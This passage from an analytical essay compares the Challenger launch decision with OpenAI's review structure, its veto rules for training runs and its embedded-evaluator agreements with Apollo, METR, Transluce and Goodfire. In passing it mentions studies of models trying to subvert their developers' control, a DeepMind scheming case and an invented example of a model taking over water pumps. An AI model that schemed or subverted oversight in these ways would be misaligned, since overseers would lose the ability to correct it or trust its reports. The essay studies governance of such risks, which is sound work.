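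Thiokol's final message to NASA included some of the evidence but not the engineers' continuing objections. The company stated that the O-rings would be about 20 degrees colder than on the coldest earlier launch and therefore harder, but it called the temperature data inconclusive and recommended launching. The commission found that the managers who made the final decision did not know that the engineers still objected or that Thiokol had first advised against launching. Their separation from the assessors let them judge independently, but it also kept them from learning what the assessors thought.

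### OpenAI's review structure

OpenAI also has some people assess and others decide, although they all work for the same company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile a Capabilities Report of test results and anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, then judges whether the model has reached a High or Critical threshold, or asks for deeper testing. If the model needs safeguards, staff write a Safeguards Report on the ways severe harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or propose stronger safeguards or different conditions. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

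The two reports could support a fairly clean division between assessment and decision, but the advisory group has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. As with the release of Astra, that judgement depends partly on how much risk is tolerable. Under the framework, the group should also keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks, which gives some weight to launching. The advisers have therefore partly judged whether the risk is acceptable before leadership decides whether to accept it.

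Leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and may reappoint them. It can also act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". An adviser who wants another term might hesitate to oppose a launch, much as Thiokol's managers hesitated to oppose their customer.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends removing leadership's ability to override the group. That would weaken commercial pressure when decisions are made, but leadership would still choose the group's members, and the group would gain the power to decide how much risk the public should bear. If accepting risk should be the decision-maker's job, it would make more sense to stop leadership from changing the group's findings than from overruling its recommendations. Leadership could still reject advice not to release a model, but it would have to publish the group's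 risk estimate unchanged and explain why it found that risk acceptable.

A second document partly addresses this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, commits OpenAI to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that justification. The advisory group's recommendations inform the justification, as do outside experts' when they are "available and appropriate". OpenAI also explains there that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, as it later did with Astra. This practice resembles the guidelines the 1983 committee wanted, because it settles in general terms how assessors should handle an unresolved question.

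The two documents define the harm at issue differently. The Preparedness Framework covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the governance framework counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An adviser could therefore use the same test results to find no risk of severe harm under the first definition and a serious risk under the second. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, so these details may change.

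OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs in September 2026 and described them as in use by November. These give reviewers more power, because any single senior reviewer can veto a run.

Choosing who can veto a run means choosing between blocking more safe runs and allowing more dangerous ones. Suppose five reviewers judge independently, and each would object to 10% of safe runs and 60% of dangerous ones.

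| Rule for stopping a run | Safe runs stopped | Dangerous runs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer objects | 41% | 1% |
| At least three of the five object | 0.9% | 32% |

The reviewers have the same evidence and skill under both rules. OpenAI's rule is the cautious one and suits a company that thinks continuing a dangerous run is much worse than stopping a safe one. In practice, reviewers who work together probably share blind spots, so a veto would catch fewer dangerous runs than the table suggests.

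### Agreements with outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

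| Organisation | What it will study | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site, with access to safety case documents |
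| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

According to the announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, unreleased versions of models and discussions with staff. OpenAI also presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

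Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Under the terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

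The rule about confirmation protects readers from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over unwelcome testimony. How much the right to report a refusal offsets this control depends on how readers interpret the refusal. Suppose OpenAI would decline to confirm 10% of harmless statements, for reasons such as trade secrets, and 50% of damaging ones. A reader who thought a statement had a 20% chance of being damaging should raise that to about 56% after a refusal. If OpenAI declined nearly everything, the reader would learn almost nothing from a refusal.

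Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower task, a review of how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Outsiders will therefore examine part of the evidence that goes into OpenAI's safety cases. According to thezvi, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to do a longer assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform release decisions.

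Critics think the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

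Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would cover less than METR had proposed. The critics seem right that the assessors do not have employee-like access, since an ordinary employee can usually talk to colleagues without asking permission. OpenAI may still keep the promise later, and four groups with partial access will probably find problems that none of them would have found from outside.

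The limits on scope matter for values as well as for thoroughness. The four organisations nominally assess only evidence, since none has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but OpenAI helped choose the questions they would study. As thezvi points out, none of them will mainly check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor can answer the agreed question honestly without addressing the one the company would find least comfortable.

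### How the frameworks score on decisions

OpenAI's arrangements look less unusual when compared with those of other companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%.

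Among the decision-making criteria, companies did best at describing how they decide whether to proceed with a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this, and OpenAI was one of six that scored 75%. Companies did worst on having a committee of managers dedicated to risk. The median score was zero, and only G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored highly, at 90%. OpenAI scored zero despite its Safety Advisory Group, perhaps because the study assesses advisory committees separately. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on having people who can challenge management's decisions.

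None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression, so all scored zero on that criterion. OpenAI's later terms for Apollo come closer to such a promise, because they forbid redactions made only to hide bad news.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do, and accept that the scoring involved subjective judgement. Thiokol and NASA would probably have scored well for having a defined launch procedure. The criteria on challenge and non-interference seem more informative about whether an unwelcome assessment would still stand when the decision was made.

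### Three benefits of independence

People who call for independent assessors may hope that these assessors will be under less commercial pressure, criticise the safety case more thoroughly, or keep their own values out of the assessment. An assessor who is under less commercial pressure or is more critical can still let their own values influence the assessment.

Commercial pressure comes from what an assessor stands to gain or lose. If a regulator pays an assessor the same fee whatever the verdict, and the developer has no say in who gets the next contract, the assessor has little reason to favour the launch. The assessor may still demand strong evidence because they think an attack on a water supply would be terrible. Conversely, a developer's own employee could apply a regulator's fixed threshold without weighing consequences, yet still fear for their job if the estimate came out too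 high.

Criticism often improves when the critic has different values. Suppose a colleague who wants the launch has a 20% chance of noticing that the 300 trials all shared a fault, because the result looks right to them, while a sceptic who fears an attack has a 70% chance. Working independently, two such colleagues would have a 36% chance of finding the fault, while one colleague and the sceptic would have a 76% chance. Once the sceptic has found the fault, anyone can confirm it, whatever they feel about the launch. Similarly, the outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case set out to show that the system was unsafe.

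A sceptic can be unfair, and might dismiss good trials as readily as bad ones. A critic who favours the launch would be more likely to notice that. An organisation that wants thorough criticism should therefore probably include people with opposed values and require each to point to something others can check, instead of looking for one person with no values.

Independence comes in degrees, and Goodfire is an example. Its interpretability work can supply criticism because it may find problems that OpenAI's staff would have missed. But its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI might then get the second benefit while the public gets little of the first.

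### Assessors who do not know the decision

A strict separation of roles would keep assessors from knowing what the decider intends, so that they could not slant their findings to suit it. The 1996 committee's objection applies here, because assessors who don't know the decision may address the wrong question, even if their work is excellent.

In the invented example, the assessors examined whether the model could take over the pumps without human help. But suppose the board is choosing between a public release and a release to 500 vetted engineers. For the public release, the board may mainly need to know how much the model would help a moderately skilled attacker, and the trials provide little evidence about that because they involved no human help. For the restricted release, the board needs to know how likely one of the 500 is to misuse the model or lose control of an account. The assessors'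 figure of 2.2% doesn't measure either of these, however carefully they calculated it.

Assessors also use their time better if they know the threshold. An assessor told only that the board wanted "more evidence" might order another 3,000 trials with the old prompts because they were easy to arrange, even if only a second independent team could bring the more worried assessor's figure below the 5% threshold.

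Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case for evaluators working more closely with developers. Outside evaluators used to test mostly final models, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend on the company's controls and norms as much as on the model. An evaluator who saw only the finished model could accurately report that it behaved well and still miss these risks.

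An assessor who works closely with the deciders and knows that the threshold is 5% can find reasons to lower an estimate from 5.4% to 4.9%. The assessor could reduce this temptation by recording the starting probability and the method before learning the threshold, then using the threshold only to decide which further tests are worth doing. The deciders could tell the assessor about the options and the deadline without saying which answer they hope for.

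That last precaution is hard to take inside a company with a launch date, because everyone already knows which answer would be welcome. Thiokol's engineers knew exactly what NASA was deciding, and this helped them ask the right question. But once their executives had signed a different recommendation, the engineers had no way to put their own in front of the managers who made the final decision.
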